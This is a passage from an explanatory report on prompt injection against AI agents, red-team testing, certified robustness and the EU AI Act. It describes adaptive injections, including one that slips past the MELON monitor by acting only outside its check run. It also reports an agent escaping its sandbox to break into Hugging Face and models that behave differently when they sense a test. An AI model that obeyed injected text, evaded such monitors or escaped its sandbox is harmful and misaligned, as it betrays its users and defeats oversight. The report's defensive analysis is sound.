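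Proofpoint, a security company, had not seen criminals use these methods regularly or on a large scale. Some of the tools may not work. In one PDF, for example, the instruction was in a part of the file that an agent might never read. Proofpoint's explanation for the limited use is that criminals do well enough by deceiving people, so they have little reason to change. If so, attacks on agents should increase as firms give agents more of the work that people now do, because there will be fewer people to deceive.

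Real-world attacks have mostly been less dramatic. Researchers at Unit 42, a security team, found a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve its advertisements. Microsoft (2026) reports that "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites increasingly plant promotional text in an assistant's memory, so that it later recommends the company's products. This exploits the same weakness that Zhang and colleagues tested. The advertisers steal nothing, but people who rely on the assistant get worse advice without knowing it.

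Some website owners have put instructions on their pages for visiting AI assistants to delete every file on their users' computers, according to Google research quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Google thought the instructions were too simple to succeed.

### How common injections are on the web

Khodayari and colleagues measured how many web pages contain malicious instructions, which can't be determined from the 32% rise Google reported. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for about 4,000 typical phrases and checked the matches. More than half were harmless, often because the page was an article about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

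Criminals placed few of these injections, and website owners placed about 80% of them. After adding injections from two other sources, Khodayari and colleagues had a total of 15,387. Roughly 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common type was an instruction to produce random numbers. Most of the injections were invisible to human readers, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total.

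Khodayari and colleagues tested how often injections work by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different examples. They gave each model every page in four formats.

| Type of model | Runs | Followed the injection | Warned of the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

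The format in which models received a page made a large difference. Small models followed 8% of the injections when given only the page's plain text. A page's code often shows that a passage is invisible to readers, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

A firm whose agents read a million typical pages a day would encounter about eight pages with injections. If its models obeyed 0.6% of those injections, one would succeed about every three weeks, usually spoiling a summary. This is a rough estimate. The search missed injections that were worded in unfamiliar ways, written in languages other than English, placed on private pages, or shown only to AI visitors. Pages about jobs and shopping had more injections than pages about banking, so the risk depends on what an agent reads. The test also involved writing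 summaries, whereas a complete agent may have better safeguards or more ways to do harm.

Zhang and colleagues achieved 87.5%, compared with 0.6% on the open web, partly because they put in more effort. Most injections on the web copy a few well-known phrases and are aimed at any AI system that reads them, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a trained attacker against one kind of agent. The low rate on the open web is therefore weak evidence that a firm would be safe from an attacker who targeted it specifically.

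### When agents pay bills and write code

Giving an agent control of payments can let an attacker steal more before anyone notices, because the agent pays faster than a person. Suppose a clerk pays 12 invoices an hour, averaging $500 each, and an agent pays six a minute. If an attacker diverts every payment and the firm discovers this after an hour, it loses $6,000 with the clerk and $180,000 with the agent. Each wrong payment costs the same in both cases, so the harm ratio, k, is the same, but the agent makes 30 times as many wrong payments in that hour.

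Finding out what happened can also take longer. Adversa AI's digest includes an analysis of an OpenAI agent that took more than 17,000 logged actions as it escaped from its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That agent was not hijacked, but a hijacked agent could leave a log just as long. One person reading 17,000 entries at ten seconds each would need about 47 hours.

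When agents write most of a firm's code, an attack can also reach the firm's customers. An injected instruction, or a poisoned model like Semgrep's, could put a security hole into a product that thousands of other firms install. Human review helps only with the code people have time to read. If agents write 10,000 lines a day and the staff can read 2,000 carefully, a flaw on a random line has an 80% chance of going unread.

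Agents could also spread bad code faster. An attacker might slip a harmful update into a software package used by 1,000 firms, and the package's maintainers might withdraw it after 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty file. If staff at each firm install updates once a week at random times, about eight firms will install the bad version, whereas all 1,000 will if agents check for and install updates every hour. Frequent updates also deliver repairs sooner, and many programs already update themselves without AI, so agents add to the danger mainly where a person used to decide whether to install something.

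Some actions also can't be reversed. A firm can't make a stolen document secret again, and it may not recover a payment sent abroad, though it can withdraw a false summary and restore deleted files from a backup the agent couldn't reach. Dependence therefore increases the harm from an attack most when a firm lets agents take irreversible steps without approval.

### Defences that limit what a hijacked agent can do

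One kind of defence tries to stop the model from following injected instructions, either by training it or by screening what it reads. *AgentDojo*, a widely used test, measures what this does to an agent's usefulness. *AgentDojo* (2024) sets agents 97 realistic tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and includes 27 goals that an attacker might pursue by injection. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports how many of the user's tasks GPT-4o completed while under attack:

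| Defence | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| A detector that looks for injections | 32% |
| Marking outside text so that the model can recognise it | 66% |
| Repeating the user's request | 70% |

The detector almost halved the agent's usefulness, probably because it also withheld text that the agent needed. The other two methods made the agent slightly more useful, perhaps because they kept it on its task. These figures measure whether the agent completed the user's task, but it may have carried out the attacker's too. The test is also flawed because in some tasks the injection replaces information the agent needs, such as the details of the bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attacker.

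CaMeL is built on the assumption that the model can't reliably recognise an attack. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model that sees only the user's request writes a short program listing all the steps. For a request to pay the December bill, the program might open the bill, find the amount and account number, and make the payment. Text from the bill goes into the program as data. A hidden instruction to send the firm's contracts has no effect, because no step in the program sends them.

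The design limits this protection in two ways. The program could still send money to a false account number in the bill, so the system also needs rules about which data an agent may use for a payment. And the system can't write a program in advance for some useful requests, such as a manager telling an agent to do whatever the accountant's latest email asks, because the steps depend on the email.

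The planning model also has to know in advance what form each tool's output will take, because it writes the program before seeing any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents that exchange messages, found that agents needed full descriptions of every tool's output to be reasonably useful. The paper calls writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job. That may be true for a firm that controls its own tools, but PromptArmor counted 664 tools that changed the inputs they accept within about six weeks. If outputs change as often, the descriptions will need regular updates.

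Simpler limits can protect money without any advance in AI. In the invoice example, the firm could hold every payment to a new account until a person approves it. If 2% of invoices involve a new account, staff would check about seven of the 360 invoices each hour, and no payment diverted to a new account could go out without a person seeing it. The payment software has to enforce the rule, because an attacker might get the model to ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* describes a flaw that let an attacker choose an agent's settings. Until OpenAI fixed it, a single malicious link could create a new agent inside a company's ChatGPT account with access to the victim's email and files. Adversa AI adds that the new agent ran with approvals switched off.

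Some companies that sell agents now assume that an attack will succeed. Mick McNeil, whose company Deliverance AI supplies agents to banks, told Constantin that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (*Deliverance AI's CEO says no agent platform can stop every hijacking*, 2026). The company's agents can use only the tools and data that an administrator has approved, and in current deployments they make recommendations while people approve anything significant. A bank that works this way saves less labour than it hoped, but it keeps staff who can do the work if it has to switch the agents off.

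## What testing before release can and cannot show

Before releasing an AI system, a developer can have people or programs attack it and count how often the attacks succeed. Developers call this red-teaming. A low count may mean the system is hard to break, or only that the testers used weak attacks or stopped early.

### How a red-team test works

Testers start with a threat model. In one scenario from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a user asked an AI assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker could write only part of one marketing email in the inbox, and aimed to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Contestants knew exactly which action they had to make the assistant take.

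Testers then choose where the attacks will come from. The cheapest method is to replay a fixed list of old attacks. People or programs can also invent new ones by trial and error. A typical program has a language model write a batch of attacks, tries them on the target, and has the language model improve the ones that came closest to working. Every test also limits the number of attempts. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed two such programs about 250 attempts at each task.

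Finally, testers have to decide which attacks succeeded. In most scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded the agent's reply for signs that would alert the user. Language models are imperfect judges because attacks can fool them too, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked all their successful attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of three Claude models, counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agreed. That rule removes false alarms, but it can't recover a successful jailbreak that the first check missed.

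Measured success rates depend on how testers count attacks as well as how they judge them. Contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' study made 271,588 attempts but submitted only 67,634 for judging, usually after seeing how the agent had responded. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the attempts or 12.8% of the submissions. Against Claude Opus 4.5, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded, yet contestants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The 35% figure is more relevant to a firm worried about a determined attacker.

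### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose testers make 1,000 random trials and the system never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If attacks fail in all of 1,000 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. The Decoder reports that attacks on a browser agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. By the same rule, the agent could still be vulnerable in up to 2.3% of situations, even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those it will meet.

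Limits on the failure rate inferred from testing apply only to inputs like those in the test, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. For example, a spam filter might fail on any message containing one particular ten-letter code. Testing it on a million ordinary messages would almost certainly not reveal the flaw, but an attacker who discovered the code could get every message through.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

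Real attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight. Probably some scenarios were easy to break and others resisted nearly every attempt. Testers therefore can't calculate the success rate after 200 attempts from the rate after one, and have to make all 200.

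Even 200 attempts may be too few. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. If contestants had been running out of ideas, successes would have slowed.

A small pilot can also miss a problem that becomes large in wider use. Suppose an email agent handles 1,000 messages a day in a pilot, one message in 1,000 contains an attack, and 1% of attacks succeed. The agent will fail once every 100 days on average, so a month-long pilot will probably see no failures. If the supplier then sells the agent to customers who together receive 300 million messages a day, it will fail 3,000 times a day at the same rates. The pilot's finding that the failure rate was very low would still be correct.

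### Attacks designed to beat a particular defence

Researchers often test a new defence against older attacks that were not designed to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
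|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions in two runs | 95% |

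Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are versions of the two methods that slightly increased GPT-4o's usefulness in the *AgentDojo* results. They held the success rate of *AgentDojo*'s ready-made attacks to as little as 1%. One adaptive attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a security check that the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request did not protect the agent, because the attacker's task now appeared to be a necessary first step toward fulfilling that request.

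Attacks on MELON, a defence against prompt injection, succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent once as normal, then again with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction to act must have come from the outside text, and MELON raises an alarm. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON with an automated search for attacks, which succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When they gave the search a full description of MELON, it produced an injection telling the agent to ignore the malicious instruction if it was summarising a file. This kept the malicious action out of the second run, where MELON would have detected it, and raised the success rate to 95%.

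Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69%. This compares one program with the combined efforts of many people, but it still means that a developer who tests only with programs will miss attacks that people can find.

These results show that the defences can fail, but not how often criminals would beat them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power and let them see how confident each detector was that a message was malicious. They were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to break. They also accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Khodayari and colleagues' survey of the web found that such attackers place most of the injections now in circulation. Testing a defence with old attacks is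 a fair guide to how well it will stop them, but a poor guide to whether it will stop a targeted attack.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A mathematical proof can show that a defense works, but only against narrowly defined attacks.

### When more attacks don't make a safer agent

Developers also train models on successful attacks, which should make the next version more resistant. A study by He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection of attacks gives better protection. They ran two automated attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% of the tasks and collected 4,282 successful attacks, while PISmith succeeded on 69% and collected 7,132.

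The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods that had not been used to train either one. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model imitates examples of correct behaviour instead of learning from rewards. The table gives the number of test tasks, out of 40, in which the most effective attack hijacked the agent.

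| Model and type of training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

The program that found more attacks produced the weaker agent in three cases out of four. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B. Training therefore helped in every case, and the only surprising result is that the larger collection of attacks didn't help more.

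The evidence that the larger collection helped less is thin. Three of the four differences are only one or two tasks, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the fourth, 19 against 11, about one time in ten. The two collections for Llama-8B were also almost the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks. For Qwen3-4B, where the sizes differed substantially, the larger collection did worse with one type of training and slightly better with the other. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a larger collection guarantees a safer agent, but not to think that a larger collection usually makes an agent less safe.

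He and colleagues attribute this to the programs finding the same few tricks over and over. Once a program has hijacked an agent by claiming the user's task is finished, it can earn more rewards by rewording that claim than by searching for a new trick. Both programs had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

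To check this, He and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique and measured how well the techniques found so far explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, while the team's own program, which gets an extra reward for succeeding with a new technique, reached about 0.6. After three models were trained on that program's attacks, attacks succeeded against them in at most four of the 40 tasks, even with about 250 attempts at each task. *AutoPI* (2026) describes another program that reports variety of technique as a result, and notes that most earlier programs for injection attacks had left it implicit.

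Someone buying an AI agent would learn more from the number of distinct attack techniques used to test or train it than from the total number of attacks. A supplier that says its agent has survived or learned from 10,000 attacks may have used 10,000 different ones, or thousands of versions of a few.

A buyer also needs to know whether the agent can still do its job, since an agent that refuses every request would pass any test of resistance to attack. With no attack present, Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training by imitation and only about 16% after. He and colleagues' method avoided this loss on Qwen3-4B, which completed 62% of ordinary tasks before training and 65% after.

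### Two public competitions that cannot be compared

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has run two large public competitions with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The 2025 competition lasted from 8 March to 6 April and offered $171,800 in prizes. The British institute and its American counterpart coordinated the judging. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 people took part and found successful attacks on all 22 models in all 44 scenarios. Direct attacks, in which the attacker was the agent's user, succeeded 5.7% of the time, while indirect injections, in which the attacker hid instructions in material the agent read, succeeded 27.1% of the time.

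The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attack was enough to break 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attacks were enough to break nearly all the scenarios on most models. These attacks had already worked somewhere, so the result applies to an attacker who has a good collection of attacks and doesn't need to invent new ones.

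In the later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference between these rates and the earlier 27.1% is not a reliable measure of a year's improvement, because the two competitions measured different things. The 2025 rate counts successes per user session, and the later one counts them per attempt. Counted per attempt, the 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts in 2025 would be a rate of 3.4%, whereas the published average for all attacks was 12.7%. In most of the later scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack from the user, so some attacks that would have counted in 2025 failed. The scenarios, the models and most of the prize money had also changed.

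Replaying the same attacks on two models gives a fairer comparison. When Dziemian and colleagues did this, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model still had an advantage, because contestants had been able to adapt their attacks to Gemini 2.5 Pro but could not try Gemini 3 Pro.

The advantage can grow over time. The organisers gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its models so that it could improve those models. This makes later models safer against those attacks, but a good score on the old collection then becomes weaker evidence that a model can resist new attacks.

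### What developers report about their latest models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's are unusually detailed about prompt injection. The table combines figures that VentureBeat, The Decoder and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) took from cards published in 2026.

| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | Opus 4.6 | 0% |
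| Operating a computer by its screen, 1 attempt | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% |
| Same, by the 200th attempt | Opus 4.6 | 78.6% |
| Same, by the 200th attempt, with extra safeguards | Opus 4.6 | 57.1% |
| Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 2.09% |
| Same | Fable 5 | 0.41% |
| Gray Swan's injection benchmark, after 15 attempts | Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Same | Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Same | Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
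| Same | Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 0% |

Attack success rates for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6%, so the setting and the number of attempts can matter more than the model. Comparing Opus 4.6's 0% for coding with Opus 5's 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark would wrongly suggest that Anthropic's models had become easier to attack. Comparisons within one test are more useful. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate was almost two-thirds lower for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8.

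Small differences in test results are less informative. The gap between 2.8% and 2.6% may be chance, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and Fable's additional safeguards are mainly meant to prevent misuse in fields such as biology and hacking.

Later system cards report further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its users less often than any other model in the comparison. Because a model can get better at resisting injected instructions while getting worse at refusing its user's malicious requests, a single "robustness"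 score would hide one of the changes.

Outsiders sometimes read a developer's test results differently than the developer does. In June, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best result yet seen on Gray Swan's benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, stresses that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. These statements can both be true, because in Anthropic's own coding and computer-use tests Mythos 5 did better than one earlier model and worse than another. Simula adds that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show similar setbacks.

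Developers also change their tests. For example, Anthropic judged Sonnet 5's resistance to prompt injection partly on a new benchmark. New tests are necessary once models have learned to resist the old ones, but their scores can't be compared directly with earlier scores. To show a trend, a developer would have to run both the old and new tests on at least one model.

### What a test before release leaves out

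A test can include only the attacks its designers or contestants think of. The conditional trick that beat MELON would not have appeared on any list of old attacks, because it made sense only against that defence.

The system may also change after the test. A developer can update the model or its safeguards, and a customer can connect it to new tools. The connectors that PromptArmor tracked changed so often that a test result from June may no longer apply in August.

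Even without any later change, the customer may be using a different system from the one the developer tested. Anthropic ran some of its tests of Opus 5.5's response to malicious requests without the extra safeguards it applies in its own products, so users of those products may be better protected than the results suggest. Other customers may be less protected than a test result suggests. If a firm read that Opus 4.6 had resisted every injection in a restricted coding environment, then used it to operate computers through their screens, the relevant figure would be 57.1% or 78.6%. To find out how well its own system resists injections, the firm would have to repeat the test with its own tools, documents and permissions.

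A newer difficulty is that models may behave differently in a test. Anthropic's latest release is again one model with two sets of safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Before releasing it, the company examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, such signs were linked to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

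The audit looked at general behaviour, so the 43% doesn't mean that injection test results are wrong by a similar amount. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. If this awareness makes the model more cautious, tests will underestimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. Developers could check by running the same attack in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one, then comparing the success rates.

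### How far testing raises the cost of an attack

A system that attackers can eventually break may still be worth testing and improving, because a harder target takes more work to break. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, contestants made about 12 attempts for each success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. If each attempt takes five minutes, a success takes about one hour against Gemini and nearly 17 hours against Claude.

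The system cards suggest that models have continued to get harder to break. If Digital Applied's figures for coding are rates per attempt, an attacker would need an average of 48 attempts to break Opus 4.8 and 244 to break Fable 5. At the success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker who made 15 attempts against each of 1,000 similar targets would break about 55 if the targets ran on Opus 4.8 and about 20 if they ran on Opus 5.

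*Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* reports that by 5 June 2026, outsiders had made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Fable 5 in a public bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. They found two jailbreaks that worked for particular tasks but no universal one, which would work across many kinds of request. HEAL Security puts the effort at more than 1,000 hours. But within days of the model's release on 9 June, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced that he had got past its safeguards.

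Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Someone who wants help with one dangerous task doesn't need a universal jailbreak, and participants in the bug bounty had already found two narrower ones. The 1,000 hours are therefore evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but they don't show how long a firm's own system would last against an attacker with a single aim.

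Whether extra work deters attackers depends on what a successful attack is worth. Seventeen hours of work may deter a thief who hopes to steal $100, but not one who could extort money from every hospital that uses the same model. A level of resistance that once deterred attackers may therefore stop deterring them as more organizations use the model.

An attacker who spends 17 hours finding an attack can publish it, and others can then copy it in minutes. How long customers stay exposed then depends on how quickly the developer learns of the attack and repairs the model, so a developer that tests only before release will leave its customers exposed for longer.

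## Certification: mathematical guarantees and legal approval

In AI security, "certified" can mean that a model has a mathematically proven property, or that a company has met the legal conditions for selling it. A proof can cover every attack up to a stated size, including attacks nobody has invented yet, which red-teaming cannot do. Legal approval covers the whole product and the company selling it, but a company can get approval without proving anything about attacks.

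### How randomized smoothing works

The best-known method for certifying large image classifiers is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection it gives. A smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. No change to the picture smaller than a certain radius, R, can alter that label:

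R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ (sigma) is the strength of the noise, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. pA is the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and pB is the share that get the second most common. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 99% becomes 2.33 and 1% becomes −2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

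If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof works because an attacker can only move the centre of the noise. The noisy copies of the altered picture overlap heavily with those of the original, so the share with the right label can only fall gradually as the change grows. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would be most vulnerable to an attacker. For that classifier, a change of size 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to 91%, and a change of size 1 lowers it to 63%. The share reaches 50% at 1.16, where the label could flip. The proof doesn't depend on how the ordinary classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

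A smoothed classifier can certify a wrong label, because a certificate guarantees only that the label is stable. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

### What a radius of 1.16 covers

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change equal to the certified radius of 1.16 evenly over them, each value moves by about three-quarters of one brightness level on the usual scale of 255. The attack that made VGG-19 mislabel a robin changed values by up to 4 levels, which makes it about five times as large as the radius.

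Suppose a sticker covers 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the picture, and changes each value there by half the range from black to white. The size of that change is 43, or 37 times the certified radius. The certificate therefore gives no protection against the attacks on road signs that researchers have tried on real cars.

Better classifiers can't close this gap. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues' procedure can certify is about 3.8 times σ, the strength of the noise. Certifying a radius of 43 would require a σ of more than 11, but the whole range from black to white is 1, so the picture would be unrecognisable. A certificate against stickers needs another method, which limits how much of the picture an attacker can change instead of the total size of the change.

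More noise also costs accuracy. These are the 2019 results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Size of change | Correct and certified | Correct when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Under the break-even model, attacks must be fairly common before the widest guarantee is worthwhile. Suppose a firm is choosing between the classifiers in the top and bottom rows, and a successful attack costs it 100 times as much as an ordinary error. Suppose also that every attack has size 3 and succeeds against the top-row classifier. If the firm counts only the guaranteed 12%, it should choose the bottom-row classifier only if at least one input in 53 is an attack.

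Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds in 2019, because the classifier had to label 100,000 noisy copies. At that speed, certifying a million pictures a day would take nearly 1,300 graphics cards. Labelling a picture without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then returned no label 12% of the time. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also force this result, using changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. A hospital that used such a system would still need doctors to read the unlabelled scans.

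### Newer results for images

Most of the progress since 2019 has come from removing the noise before classification. A separate model cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, are very good at this cleaning. By 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had used one to raise certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 49% in 2019 to 71%.

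The diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly, so the cleaned pictures it gives the classifier are slightly unnatural. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle these pictures and reports the best certified accuracy so far on ImageNet and two smaller collections. Advances like these certify more pictures, but only against the same kind of small, spread-out change. They would matter most where an attacker's changes have to be invisible, such as in a medical scan that a doctor also looks at.

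### Certificates for language models

Text has no brightness levels, so certificates for language models count changed characters or words. SmoothLLM, the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, scrambles random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and goes with the majority result. This works because many jailbreaks contain a finely tuned string that stops working when altered. The guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested two kinds of jailbreak and found that their success rate declined gradually as more characters changed. It proposes a weaker certificate, which assumes only that a scrambled jailbreak fails with a known probability.

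The weaker version can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a jailbreak still works on 30% of scrambled copies, and the system takes a majority vote over ten copies. The jailbreak gets a majority about 5% of the time, so an attacker who sends it 15 times has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Another approach deletes words. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep the fixed parts of a prompt and randomly remove pieces of the rest, so that many copies contain nothing the attacker changed. In a simplified example, a prompt has 100 words, each copy keeps 20, and the attacker changes three. About 49% of the copies then contain a changed word. Even if the attacker controls the answers to all of those, the original answer keeps its majority as long as more than 99%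 of the copies gave it before the attack. If the attacker changes four words, 60% of the copies contain one, and the guarantee no longer holds.

If each copy kept only five words, the guarantee could cover up to 12 changes, but five words out of 100 rarely make sense. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the model to recover the meaning of text with missing words. On Llama-3, their method cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on ordinary requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that scramble characters. The 1.2% is a test result, with the usual limits of testing, and the guarantee covers only a bounded number of changes.

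This limit is serious because the certificates fit automated attacks that add a short string to a harmful request, and many real attacks are very different. A user who writes a jailbreak from scratch isn't altering an existing prompt, and an instruction hidden in an email can easily be 30 words long.

Other work removes practical obstacles. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a defence that only needs to query the model, so a firm could use it with a closed commercial model. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) deals with conversations, where small risks add up. If each reply independently has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all 20 replies in a conversation are safe is only 82%.

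For AI agents, a guarantee about actions may be more useful than one about the model's answers. In CaMeL, hidden text can't add a step to the agent's plan, even if the model misreads it. The ordinary program around the model provides that guarantee, and engineers know how to check such programs.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the main law that explicitly requires protection against adversarial attacks. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring, exam marking, CV sorting and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. The Commission's *Article 15* includes data poisoning, model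 poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks providers must guard against.

Article 15 sets no required radius, attack success rate or number of attempts, though it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Attackers succeed far more often in 200 attempts than in one, as Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 showed, and Article 15 doesn't specify which rate a provider should use. It also requires both accuracy and robustness without specifying how much of one a provider may give up for the other. A bank that smoothed its model to get a wide robustness guarantee could fail to meet the requirement for appropriate accuracy.

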